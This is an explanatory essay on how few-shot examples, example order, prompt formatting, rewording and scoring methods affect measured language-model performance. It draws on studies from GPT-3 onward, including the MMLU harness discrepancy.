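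Meta-learning normally means learning how to learn, so the term suggests that GPT-3 could learn a new task from the examples in its prompt. A footnote in the paper defines it more loosely, to cover both learning a task from scratch and recognizing one from training. As nost later observed, this definition counts anything that makes extra examples useful as meta-learning. Brown and colleagues thought that whether GPT-3 learned or recognized a task probably depended on the task. In their view, it must have learned to translate during pre-training, but it might be learning from the prompt when it unscrambled words or used made-up ones.

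In late May 2020, immediately after the GPT-3 paper came out, nostalgebraist (2020) criticized it in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* for having many graphs of score against model size but only two of score against the number of examples. One covered SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The score rose with the first example and then stayed nearly flat, which doesn't look like gradual learning.

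The arithmetic tests puzzled nost more. GPT-3 saw 50 solved sums before each new one, and it is hard to say what the fiftieth contributes beyond the first 49. If the model learned addition from its training text, it shouldn't need 50 examples to show that the plus sign has its usual meaning. If it can instead infer arbitrary rules from examples, that would be remarkable, but ordinary addition is a bad way to test it, and a better test would give the plus sign a new meaning.

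A base model also imitates writers' mistakes, so even the fiftieth correct sum in a prompt could be evidence of how careful the writer is. Someone who gets 2% of sums wrong has only a 36% chance of getting 50 right in a row, so each further correct answer makes it a little more likely that the writer is careful. The model's score could rise with more examples for this reason, without the model learning any arithmetic.

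Nost was more impressed by an experiment that the paper treated as minor. The prompt defined an invented word, "farduddle", as jumping up and down really fast, and GPT-3 used it in a sensible sentence about a game of tag. GPT-3 could only have learned the word's meaning from the prompt. Brown and colleagues apparently tried six such words and never ran a larger test. In a later review of the post, nost stood by most of the criticism but admitted to wrongly assuming that nobody would use few-shot prompts for practical work, when OpenAI intended people to.

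### Translating French without examples

A hundred pairs of sentences cannot teach French to a model that doesn't know any, yet examples raised GPT-3's French translation scores considerably. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, took the examples out and changed the wording instead. Their simplest prompt was this, with the sentence to translate after the first colon:

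```
French: [sentence]
English:
```

The translations were scored with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100. BLEU counts how many of the words and short word sequences in the output also appear in a human translation, and lowers the score if the output is too short. A good translation loses points if its wording differs from the human one, and a reply in the wrong language scores close to 0.

| Prompt | Solved examples | 6.7B model | 13B model |
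|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's style, as OpenAI reported it | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| | 1 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| OpenAI's style, as Reynolds and McDonell reproduced it | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" and "English:" | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| A "masterful French translator" translates the phrase | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

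On the 13B model (13 billion weights), the bare prompt scored 33.3 with no examples, while OpenAI's style of prompt scored 27.9 with ten. Adding ten examples to the bare prompt, which was already clear, raised its score only to 33.4.

Adding a single example to the bare prompt lowered the score by more than five points on both models. Reynolds and McDonell looked at the outputs and found that the model was treating the example's content as relevant to the next sentence, as though both belonged to one story. For instance, if the example mentions a storm at sea, a ship might appear in the following translation. Ten unrelated examples make it much clearer that each is separate.

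Janus, the blogger behind the list-sorting result, looked into why OpenAI's zero-shot prompt did so badly. nost recounts that the model often didn't attempt a translation at all, and produced a line break or another French phrase instead. The average score hides such failures. If every real attempt scored 33.3 and everything else scored zero, a model that attempted about 56% of the sentences would average 18.7, the score of the reproduced zero-shot prompt. BLEU isn't a simple average over sentences, but the principle holds. Janus's experiment seemed to confirm that failures to attempt a translation explained much of the difference.

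Janus also compared zero-shot prompts with a control prompt that had no information about the task. Larger models got a bigger share of their few-shot score from the zero-shot prompt alone, and a smaller share from the examples. This undercuts the claim that size mainly improves learning from examples. Nost compared making that claim to praising a friend's hearing because she always catches the second time what she missed the first.

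The translation study has some serious limits. Reynolds and McDonell tested one language pair in one direction, for reasons of time and budget, and had to infer the sizes of the models that OpenAI sold access to. They could not run 64 examples, and none of their prompts matched the score of 38.3 that OpenAI had reported with that many. Their reproduction of OpenAI's one-example result on the 13B model was 7.3 points too low, which is more than the 5.4 points by which the bare prompt beat ten examples. On the 6.7B model, the bare prompt scored slightly below OpenAI's prompt style with ten examples. The study does establish that a clearer prompt can provide much of the benefit of examples when a model already knows French. Reynolds and McDonell thought examples were the best way to convey some tasks, such as ones that need an unusual format.

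A later attempt to repeat the list-sorting result, in which ten examples helped GPT-3 and a prompt written as code documentation helped it more, did not reproduce it on davinci-002, another OpenAI model. The test used lists of ten numbers because the model could already sort five under any prompt. It got about 60% right with either the plain description or the code prompt, and about 25% with 32 examples, so the code prompt gave no advantage and the examples did harm. Tests of three GPT models on a broader selection of tasks also found no consistent advantage for code-style prompts. Janus's percentages seem to describe one model and one task, so a tester shouldn't generalize from them.

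### Examples with the wrong labels

Removing the examples changes several things at once, including the length of the prompt, its layout and the kind of text it contains. A more controlled experiment keeps the examples and changes only their labels. Here is an invented pair of film reviews in three versions:

```
Correct labels:
A joy from start to finish. => positive
I walked out after an hour. => negative

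Flipped labels:
A joy from start to finish. => negative
I walked out after an hour. => positive

Symbols as labels:
A joy from start to finish. => 7
I walked out after an hour. => 3
```

If a model learns the task from the examples in its prompt, wrong labels should greatly reduce its performance. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by giving the examples random labels. They scored each of six language models, including GPT-3, in two ways, comparing either the probabilities of the labels given the text or the probabilities of the text given each label. The 26 datasets were all classification or multiple choice, and the prompts usually contained 16 examples.

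Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice, and the models still did much better than with no examples. Using more than eight examples made little difference, whether the labels were correct or random.

With two possible labels, however, a random one is correct half the time. Min and colleagues therefore also ran some of the models on nine of the datasets with every label wrong. On multiple choice, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of its gain from examples. On classification, its performance fell by nearly 10% but was still significantly better than with no examples.

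The researchers then changed other parts of the examples to see which parts helped. When they replaced the example texts with random sentences from an unrelated source, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. When they used random English words as labels, scores fell by 5 to 16 points under the first scoring method and hardly at all under the second. Giving the texts without labels, or the labels without texts, worked about as badly as giving no examples. So a model could apparently learn from the examples what sort of text to expect, which answers were available and how to lay out a reply, even when the answers in them were unreliable.

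Min and colleagues concluded that their models were not learning new tasks from the prompt, if learning a task means learning which inputs go with which labels. They warned that in-context learning might therefore fail on any task whose rule the model had not already learned in pre-training. They also pointed out that a tester can collect unlabelled texts, attach labels at random, and get nearly the full few-shot score. This supports nost's view that an ordinary zero-shot score can be far below what a model can do.

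### Why the labels sometimes matter

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) re-examined the finding on 17 of the classification datasets, mainly with GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights. The researchers changed the share of correct labels in steps and fitted a straight line to the resulting accuracy:

accuracy = a + b × (percentage of correct labels)

In their set-up the slope b was about 0.31, so going from all correct labels to all wrong ones would lower the score by around 31 points on average. On a hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between the two extremes, while on some other datasets wrong labels slightly improved the score. Min and colleagues had reported averages over datasets, which concealed this variation, though they had noted a few larger gaps, up to nearly 14 points for random labels.

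A second measure compares the effect of correct labels with the whole effect of the examples:

(score with correct labels − score with random labels) / (score with correct labels − score with no examples)

If a model scores 50% with no examples, 65% with randomly labeled examples and 70% with correctly labeled ones, then correct labels account for 5 of the 20 points gained, a ratio of 0.25. A poorly written zero-shot prompt would lower the zero-shot score and inflate the total gain, making the labels look less important than they are.

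Labels had the least effect on the datasets where the model could hardly do the task. This is a serious problem for the original experiment, because a model that is guessing does just as well with wrong labels as with correct ones. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* also found that a model is less sensitive to labels under one of the two scoring methods Min and colleagues used, the one that compares the probability of the text.

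The choice of examples affects the result too. Min and colleagues drew theirs at random from the training set. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) describes tests with examples chosen for their similarity to the question, in which random labels lowered performance significantly on almost every dataset. One likely reason is that the label of a very similar text is a good clue to the answer. For example, the label of one film review is a better clue to the label of another review of the same film than the label of a restaurant review would be.

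### Flipped labels and meaningless symbols

Flipping every label in the prompt's examples makes them contradict what the model learned in pre-training. The tester still marks the answers against the true labels, so a model scores badly if it follows the examples and well if it ignores them. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports this test on several families of models. In many families, the large models did better than the small ones when all labels were correct, then got worse as the researchers flipped more labels. The small models' scores barely changed.

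The original GPT-3 family was an exception on most of the tasks, probably because even its largest model had trouble beating chance. That model scored at chance level on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. RTE was also one of the six datasets on which Min and colleagues had tested GPT-3, though with different prompts. If GPT-3 was guessing there too, random labels could hardly have lowered its accuracy. The largest versions of Codex and InstructGPT, a GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, scored above 80% on RTE. SUBJ, a dataset of subjective and objective sentences, was an exception in the other direction. Models of every size followed its flipped labels, and the researchers could not explain why.

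*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found a similar effect in two families of open models, LLaMA and Falcon. Where the models beat chance with normal labels, flipping the labels usually made them significantly worse. It also changed how evenly they spread their probability over the possible answers, which accuracy does not measure.

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) names two things that examples might do. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the examples and applying what the model learned in pre-training. Task learning means learning a pairing of inputs and labels that pre-training did not contain. Examples with random labels can help only through task recognition. When the labels are arbitrary symbols, the model has to learn from the examples which symbol goes with which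 kind of text, since nothing in its training links a good review to the number 7.

In tests on GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT (an open family from Meta), recognition alone produced scores well above chance, but those scores did not improve with larger models or more examples. Task learning appeared as models grew, and it improved with more examples. These results reconcile much of the earlier evidence. Examples mainly help small models, and models on tasks they can barely do, to recognize the task, while larger models can also use the labels.

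It also complicates nost's claim that larger models score higher partly because they are better at inferring the task. In these classification tests, the smaller models already gained about as much from recognizing the task as the larger ones did. But several labelled examples indicate the task much more clearly than the short zero-shot prompts that GPT-3 misread. So u may be close to its ceiling for every model when the prompt has enough examples, but still rise with model size when the prompt has only an instruction.

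Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked recognition and learning during pre-training and found that the two abilities compete. The stronger the competition, the worse the model did with examples overall. Two small models, combined adaptively, beat a single model with more than twice the weights. Two models with the same few-shot score may therefore rely on quite different mixtures of recognition and learning.

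Almost all of these experiments use classification tasks, because it is easy to make a label wrong without changing anything else. Min and colleagues left open what would happen on tasks where the model writes longer answers. The model also has fairly little to learn when symbols replace the labels. It can already tell a good review from a bad one and only has to learn that 7 stands for good, which is much less than acquiring a new skill.

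### Many examples, and a language from a book

By 2024, some models accepted prompts of a million tokens, about 500 times GPT-3's limit. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal, Singh and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands of examples in a single prompt. Performance rose well above the few-shot level on a wide range of tasks, with results comparable to fine-tuning. With enough examples, the model overcame biases from pre-training and learned rules for classifying lists of numbers that it could not have recalled from ordinary text.

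The solutions still didn't account for all of the gain. On several reasoning tasks, Agarwal and colleagues got good results from prompts that contained only problems, with no answers or working. Unsolved problems can show a model what kind of question is coming, but they can't demonstrate how to solve one. Good results from a long prompt therefore don't prove learning either, unless the tester checks what happens without the answers.

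The best-known attempt to teach a model something new through its prompt involves Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) gave models a word list, a small set of translated sentences and material from a linguist's grammar. They scored the translations by chrF, which measures overlap in sequences of characters. The best model scores were 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, compared with 51.6 and 57.0 for a person who had studied the same materials. Google later reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the materials in its prompt, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

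*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), by Aycock, Stap and colleagues, separated the book's explanations from its translated example sentences. Almost all of the improvement in translation came from the sentences, so it is weak evidence that the model had applied the grammar's rules. The researchers also fine-tuned an ordinary translation model that performed as well as a model given the grammar book.

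Kalamang is the clearest counterexample to the view that examples only identify a task. The Kalamang pairs contained words the model had almost certainly never learned, whereas the French pairs could do little more than show that the task was translation, because the model already knew French. But the model had already learned English and a general skill at translating in pre-training, and it took from the prompt largely vocabulary and phrasing that it could match against the new sentence. If it could not work from the written rules, then saying it "learned Kalamang" overstates what happened, and the translation score alone would not have revealed this.

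### When examples stop helping

Most of these experiments used base models, which need examples more than models trained to follow instructions do. In January 2025, DeepSeek's researchers reported that few-shot prompting consistently worsened the performance of DeepSeek-R1, an early open reasoning model. They advised users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format. This was a short remark on the model's limitations, not a controlled experiment, so it doesn't explain why the examples worsened performance.

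*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) compares prompts that contain chain-of-thought examples, which show the working as well as the answer, with prompts that contain only an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". In 2022, chain-of-thought examples were a standard way to get a model to reason in steps. After correcting a problem in the comparison, the researchers found that recent strong models reasoned just as well without examples. The examples mainly got the models to put their answers in the expected format. Higher-quality examples didn't help either, because the models tended to ignore the working in them. Weaker models might still benefit from examples.

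An earlier finding had suggested that the working in chain-of-thought examples might not teach a model much. In a 2022 study discussed by Min and colleagues, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh put faulty working into the examples. Working taken from a different problem hurt performance badly, but wrong equations hurt it less than one might expect. It seems that the examples had to look like a solution to the problem more than they had to be correct.

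Examples might harm a reasoning model for several reasons. Its reinforcement learning may have used problems without examples, which would make a prompt full of solved problems unfamiliar. Short worked solutions may also lead it to reason more briefly. Or the content of an example may leak into the answer, as in the French translations. None of the results here distinguishes between these explanations. The distinction matters to a tester because a longer worked solution might fix the second problem but not the others.

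Base models still differ in whether examples help them. In *Think Twice*, five solved examples helped one and hurt another. If examples raise a score, a quick follow-up is to replace them with a one-sentence description of the required format. If the score stays up, the examples helped by showing the format. If it drops, a run with shuffled labels or answers can show whether the model was using the examples' content, provided it was scoring above chance to begin with.

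## Experiments on wording, format and scoring

After choosing a task and a few solved examples, a tester still has to decide how to order the examples, format the prompt and score the answers. These decisions don't change the task, but each can change the score by tens of percentage points. Researchers disagree about how much of this variation comes from the models and how much from the scoring.

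### The order of the examples

*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes on labelling film reviews as positive or negative. Each prompt placed the same four labelled reviews before a new one, and the experiment covered all 24 possible orders of the four. With some orders, a model labelled more than 85% of the new reviews correctly, comparable to training on the full dataset, but with others the same model scored around 50%, no better than chance.

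The good orders had nothing obvious in common, and an order that suited one model often failed on another. One gave 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and 51.6% on the next size down. Model size helped on some tasks. The largest GPT-3 averaged 93.9% on film reviews, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points across the prompts tried, but it averaged 71.2% on telling subjective sentences from objective ones, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points.

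Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, got a similar swing, from 54.3% to 93.4%, by reordering four examples given to a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion weights. They traced it to the model giving too much probability to labels that were frequent in the examples, appeared near the end of the prompt, or were common words in its training text. When three positive reviews came first and a negative one last, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. On DBPedia, which sorts texts into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Adding one example to a prompt with none lowered its DBPedia accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%. Zhao and colleagues found that such drops came from the model repeating the single example's label.

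They measured the bias by replacing the review with "N/A", which is neither good nor bad. After one pair of examples, the model still rated "N/A" 61.8% likely to be positive. To correct for this, they divided by the bias:

adjusted score = P(label | examples, review) / P(label | examples, "N/A")

Suppose the model rates a new review 58% positive and 42% negative. The adjusted scores are 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 for positive and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10 for negative, so the answer changes to negative. Brown and colleagues had used a similar ratio on three datasets. Because the "N/A" prompt keeps the examples, the correction also covers the bias they cause.

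The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points. In one case, the model gave "positive" too high a probability on nearly every review, but the probability was still higher for good reviews than for bad ones. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 68% gave 94% accuracy, so the model could tell good reviews from bad ones even though its score under the usual cut-off did not show this.

Lu and colleagues found that accuracy still varied a lot with order after this correction. Their own method has the model write some unlabelled reviews, classifies these under each order, and picks the order whose answers have the highest entropy:

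H = −Σ p(label) × log₂ p(label)

An order of examples that makes the model answer "positive" 95% of the time has an entropy of 0.29 bits, while an even split has 1 bit. Choosing orders with high entropy, by roughly this measure, improved scores by a relative 13% on average without extra labelled data. This method assumes that the real categories are about equally common. On a spam filter where 2% of messages are spam, it would tend to pick an order that makes the model label half of them spam.

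The problem persists in newer models. *Order Matters* (2025) finds that strong examples can give weak results in a bad order, and that orders which work well everywhere are hard to find.

### Choosing a prompt with extra answers

A tester can try several prompts and keep the best, but needs more labelled questions to tell which one is best. Perez, Kiela and Cho objected in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) that many published few-shot scores depended on such questions. A "five-shot" score might come from a prompt containing five examples, with hundreds more used to choose its wording.

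"True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models" tested how well researchers can choose a prompt's wording without extra questions to try it on. Nine models, up to the largest GPT-3, had to complete facts such as a person's birthplace. Each kind of fact had up to 16 possible wordings, and the researchers could choose between them using only the five examples in the prompt. One method was cross-validation, which hides each example in turn and checks how well the model predicts it from the other four. The chosen wordings scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for picking at random.

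Perez and colleagues concluded that earlier work may have greatly overestimated the few-shot ability of language models, whereas Nost had argued that prompting vastly underestimates what they can do. The two claims are compatible because they concern different quantities. Perez and colleagues asked what someone with five labelled examples could achieve, so using a thousand more to choose the prompt would be cheating. Nost asked what the model can do under good conditions, so using the extra examples is legitimate as long as the final score comes from questions that weren't used to choose the prompt.

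### Layout and separators

Changing only the format of a prompt can shift a score even more than reordering its examples. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports gaps of up to 76 points between prompts that differed only in formatting, on LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. The typical gap was smaller. Scores remained sensitive to formatting with larger models, more examples and instruction tuning. How well a format worked for one model was only weakly related to how well it worked for another, which casts doubt on comparisons that use a single fixed format.

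Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates one solved example from the next, trying 30 punctuation marks and other symbols. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst character was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. They equate gaps of this size with about three years of progress on the benchmark. By choosing the character, they could rank any of the three models first. A Llama model nearly nine times larger was no less sensitive to the choice, and on a test of common sense its gap was 40 points, compared with 29 for the smaller model.

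GPT-4o had the largest gap on MMLU, from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with a question mark. But its average was 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8, so the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Most of the other characters must have given fairly similar scores. A tester who picked a character at random would probably have been a few points off, with a small chance of a much larger error.

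A score of 33% is also close to what guessing would earn on a four-option exam, and GPT-4o can obviously do better than that. Either it misread the prompt or the scoring method missed its answers. Misreading seems to explain part of the effect in at least one model, because Qwen2.5-7B gained 14.2 points when the prompt stated which character separated the examples. Sensitivity to layout may also decline with very long prompts. Su and colleagues cite research in which models given hundreds of examples became much less sensitive to the order of those examples.

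### One exam, three scores

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's public ranking of open models noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored far lower on MMLU than Meta had reported. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face traced the difference to the programs used to run the test. Meta had adapted the benchmark's original code, while the ranking used the Evaluation Harness, a program from the non-profit EleutherAI. Hugging Face also ran a third program, from Stanford's HELM framework.

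All three programs put five solved questions in the prompt. They differed slightly in layout and more in how they scored the answers. The original and HELM opened with a line naming the subject of the exam, while the Harness left that line out and printed "Choices:" above the options.

One MMLU question asks how glucose gets into muscle cells, and the right answer is "A. via protein transporters called GLUT4". Suppose that, after the word "Answer:", a model gives a probability of 0.30 to the irrelevant word "Zygote", 0.25 to "A", 0.20 to "B" and less to everything else. Suppose also that it gives the rest of option A a probability of 0.4 once it has written "A", and the rest of option B a probability of 0.7 once it has written "B". These numbers are invented, but the three marking rules are the real ones:

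| Program | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The four letters only | A (0.25) beats B (0.20): right |
| HELM | Every possible next token | "Zygote" (0.30) comes first: wrong |
| Harness, early 2023 | The letter and full text of each option | B (0.20 × 0.7 = 0.14) beats A (0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10): wrong |

The same model gives the same probabilities in each row, and only one program counts its answer as correct. On the whole benchmark, the percentages of right answers included these:

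| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

The original program and HELM agreed to within 2.5 points for all eight models in the comparison. Evidently the five examples were usually enough to make the models rank one of the letters first, so cases like "Zygote" were rare. The Harness lowered the stronger models' scores and raised those of the weakest, which had been near the 25% expected from guessing. It also ranked Falcon-40B above LLaMA-65B, whereas the other two programs ranked it below. The Harness also used a different prompt, so its scoring method may not explain all of the difference in results.

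Hugging Face pointed out that someone who had retrained LLaMA-65B perfectly and tested it with the Harness would have got 48.8%, compared that with Meta's published score, and thought the training had failed. EleutherAI's contributors later changed the Harness to match the original program.

Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) tried to prevent such confusion by running the major models with simple, standard prompts and publishing every prompt and prediction. It used the same five examples per subject for every model, but made an exception to its standard prompts for Anthropic's Claude models. Harding and Sharadin's objection that the same conditions may suit one model better than another also still applies to standard prompts. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues report in *When Benchmarks are Targets* that minor changes to multiple-choice benchmarks,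 such as the order of the answer options, can alter how models compare. A ranking under one standard version may therefore depend on arbitrary details.

### Right answers marked wrong

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this apparent sensitivity comes from how the answers are marked. They ran seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and answer format but not the content of the question. They marked the answers with conventional rules, such as comparing the probabilities of the options or extracting an answer from a fixed place in the text. They also had another language model read the question, the correct answer and the response, and decide whether the response matched the correct answer in meaning.

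On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the conventional rule, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Scoring with the judge model reduced the standard deviation to half a point. It also raised the average correlation between the four open models' rankings under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On the harder science questions of GPQA Diamond, that correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so the choice of template still affected which open model ranked first.

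On mathematics problems, conventional rule-based scoring produced rankings about as stable as the judge's when the software could recognize equivalent expressions, such as 1/2 and 0.5. The judge's verdicts closely matched those of people who marked a sample of 600 answers from each benchmark.

A model's average score on a benchmark can be very steady across templates even when many of its individual answers change between right and wrong. The people who marked the answers agreed that a model was right under all 12 templates, or wrong under all 12, on only 73% of the sampled questions. On GPQA Diamond the figure was 52%. Suppose that a model gets questions 1 to 80 of a 100-question benchmark right under one template and questions 11 to 90 right under another. It scores 80% both times, but 20 of its answers have changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

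This resolves much of the conflict with the earlier studies. Hua and colleagues show that better marking can remove most of the variation in instruction-tuned models' overall scores across templates, but they don't show that a user can rely on getting the same answer however they ask. Their explanation also doesn't cover the early experiments on GPT-3, where the model had to choose between two labels and chose the wrong one, because a judge of meaning would have marked those answers wrong too.

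### Rewording the question itself

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the questions themselves, whereas *Flaw or Artifact?* changed only the material around them. A language model produced about 20 usable rewordings of each problem, for 500 problems from each of three benchmarks (two of mathematics, plus MMLU). Some rewordings were more polite, some turned the problem into a story or addressed it to a chef or a detective, and some rearranged it. A second model checked that the correct answer was still the same, and a third marked the responses, accepting, for example, "a dozen" for "12".

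Each model has three scores. The usual score counts correct answers to the original wording. The "best" score counts a problem if the model solves it under at least one wording, and the "worst" score counts it only if the model solves it under all of them. On school mathematics, Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, had a usual score of 93.4%, a best score of 99.2% and a worst score of 38.2%. Across eight open models and three benchmarks, the average gap between best and worst was 74.7 percentage points.

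The worst score counts a problem as solved only if Phi-4 solves every version of it. No single wording style produced all the failures, so the score isn't Phi-4's accuracy under the least favorable wording. A model that solved each version 95% of the time, with errors falling at random, would solve all 20 versions only 36% of the time. A worst score of 38.2% is therefore compatible with high average accuracy over the rewordings, and the gap between best and worst would grow if the researchers added more rewordings.

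Thakur and colleagues also emphasize that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, while weak models often gain more than they lose. Much of this is unavoidable, because a model that already scores 93% can gain at most seven points but can lose up to 93.

More seriously, some of the rewordings may have damaged the problems. The most harmful kind broke a problem into a series of smaller questions, and models lost 48.9% of their correct answers to it. In the paper's example, a problem about the thickness of four books, the reworded version as printed asks for the thicknesses but never gives the measurements. Phi-4 replied that it had too little information, which was correct if the full version also left them out. Other transformations removed content or added ambiguity. A model checked each result, but the researchers had no people verify its judgments. Spoiled questions could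 also explain why the eight models largely agreed on which transformations did the most harm.

Adding extra spaces to mathematics problems, which doesn't change their meaning, made the models fail 11.7% of the problems they had originally got right. The researchers had turned off random sampling, so run-to-run variation shouldn't explain this. The models' confidence only partly predicted which correct answers would hold up. Even when a model had given the words of its answer an average probability of at least 95%, rewording the problem led to a wrong answer in 18.5% of cases.

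Thakur and colleagues tested models with 7 to 34 billion weights, much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the size of the effect may differ in those. They found that, on a substantial share of questions, whether one of the tested models succeeds depends on how someone asks. This general finding agrees with the marks people gave in the study by Hua and colleagues.

### What probabilities show

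An answer shows only the model's first choice. A tester with access to the probabilities can also see whether the right answer was a close second or much less likely.

Nost tested how well small models know the order of American presidents. OpenAI's researchers had reported that models with 100 million weights identify every president as George Washington, while models with 3 billion get the order right. Nost thought this was unfair, having seen models with under a billion weights discuss more obscure subjects accurately. Nost gave GPT-2 models a list of all the presidents up to Trump, with their dates in office, instead of asking them questions, and checked the models' predictions at the start of each name. A rank of 0 meant that the right name was the top prediction, a rank of 1 meant it was the second, and so on.

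The smaller models often failed to rank the right name first and gave it a low probability. But the right name was often among their ten most likely continuations, out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. By this measure, the small models had some knowledge of the presidents that was missing from their first answers, and the difference between small and large models looked more gradual.

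It is less clear how much the models had learned about the order of the presidents. A model that had learned only which names belong to presidents could fill its top ten with them and include the right one fairly often. Comparing the right president's rank with those of later presidents would have tested more directly whether a model had learned the order. Nost also used a single prompt, expected the results to depend on it, and never finished the section.

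Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy (2023) made a more systematic comparison in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. A researcher can test whether a model has learned a rule of grammar by asking it which of two sentences is correct, for instance "The keys to the cabinet are here" or "The keys to the cabinet is here". The researcher can also measure the probability the model assigns to each sentence. Hu and Levy found that asking generally gave worse results than measuring probabilities. A model can therefore use a rule when it predicts text and still fail a question about that rule.

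To answer such a question, a model that knows the rule must also understand the question, compare two sentences and name one in the requested form. Psychologists who study children call these extra requirements task demands. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared more and less demanding tests of the same abilities, including analogies and grammar. The more demanding versions gave lower scores, and the difference was greatest for models with fewer weights or less training. This fits nost's claim that prompting exaggerates how much ability grows from one model size to the next.

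Probabilities are not always the better measure, though. The conventional rule that made Gemma-2 look so erratic in Hua and colleagues' multiple-choice tests compared probabilities. Chat models often begin a reply with something like "The correct answer is", so the probability of a bare letter in that position may not be a good guide to which option the model would go on to choose. Measuring probabilities works best on text the model would naturally write.

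### All-or-nothing marks

A marking rule can also make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose that a task has a five-digit answer, and that a model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. The tester can count correct digits or give credit only when all five are right:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average digits right, out of 5 | Whole answer right |
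|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 3.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 59% |
| 99% | 4.95 | 95% |

The model improves steadily in the second column, while in the third it is nearly useless at first and then becomes competent quite quickly. The effect is stronger for longer tasks, as in janus's example of a task with a hundred steps.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many reported jumps in ability came from the way answers were scored. When they marked GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how many symbols were wrong instead of by whether the whole answer was right, performance improved smoothly with model size rather than suddenly. Small test sets also make improvement look sudden. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts will almost certainly score zero on a test of 500 questions, just like a model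 that cannot do the task at all.

Calling the jump a mirage is right only for forecasting. Someone predicting what the next model will do should look at the smoother measure, since it can show progress while the all-or-nothing score is still zero. But for anyone who needs the whole answer to be correct, such as the account number for a bank transfer, the tool does go from useless to useful over a short range of model sizes. This was part of the disagreement between nost, who judged the text piece by piece, and janus, who looked at whether whole tasks succeeded.

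### Reporting more than one number

Since no single prompt is the correct one, a tester can use many and report how the scores are distributed. The best summary depends on what the tester wants to know. The average score estimates what a typical user would get, if the prompts resemble what users write. The highest score, confirmed on new problems, is the best evidence of what the model can do. The share of problems the model solves under every prompt shows how far someone can rely on it.

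An error bar on an ordinary score doesn't cover this variation. For a model that gets a share p of n questions right, the usual standard error is:

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 70% on 10,000 questions has a standard error of about half a point, which measures how much the score would vary across different samples of questions with the same prompt. GPT-4o's scores had a standard deviation of 8.8 points when the separator was changed, and adding questions would not reduce that variation. Two models' scores can therefore differ by several standard errors under one prompt, and their ranking can still reverse under another.

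Running every question under many prompts takes a lot of compute, but a modest number can reveal most of the problems on which a model's success depends on the wording. In Thakur and colleagues' data, one rewording per problem revealed only 30% of these problems, five revealed about three quarters, and ten revealed 93%.

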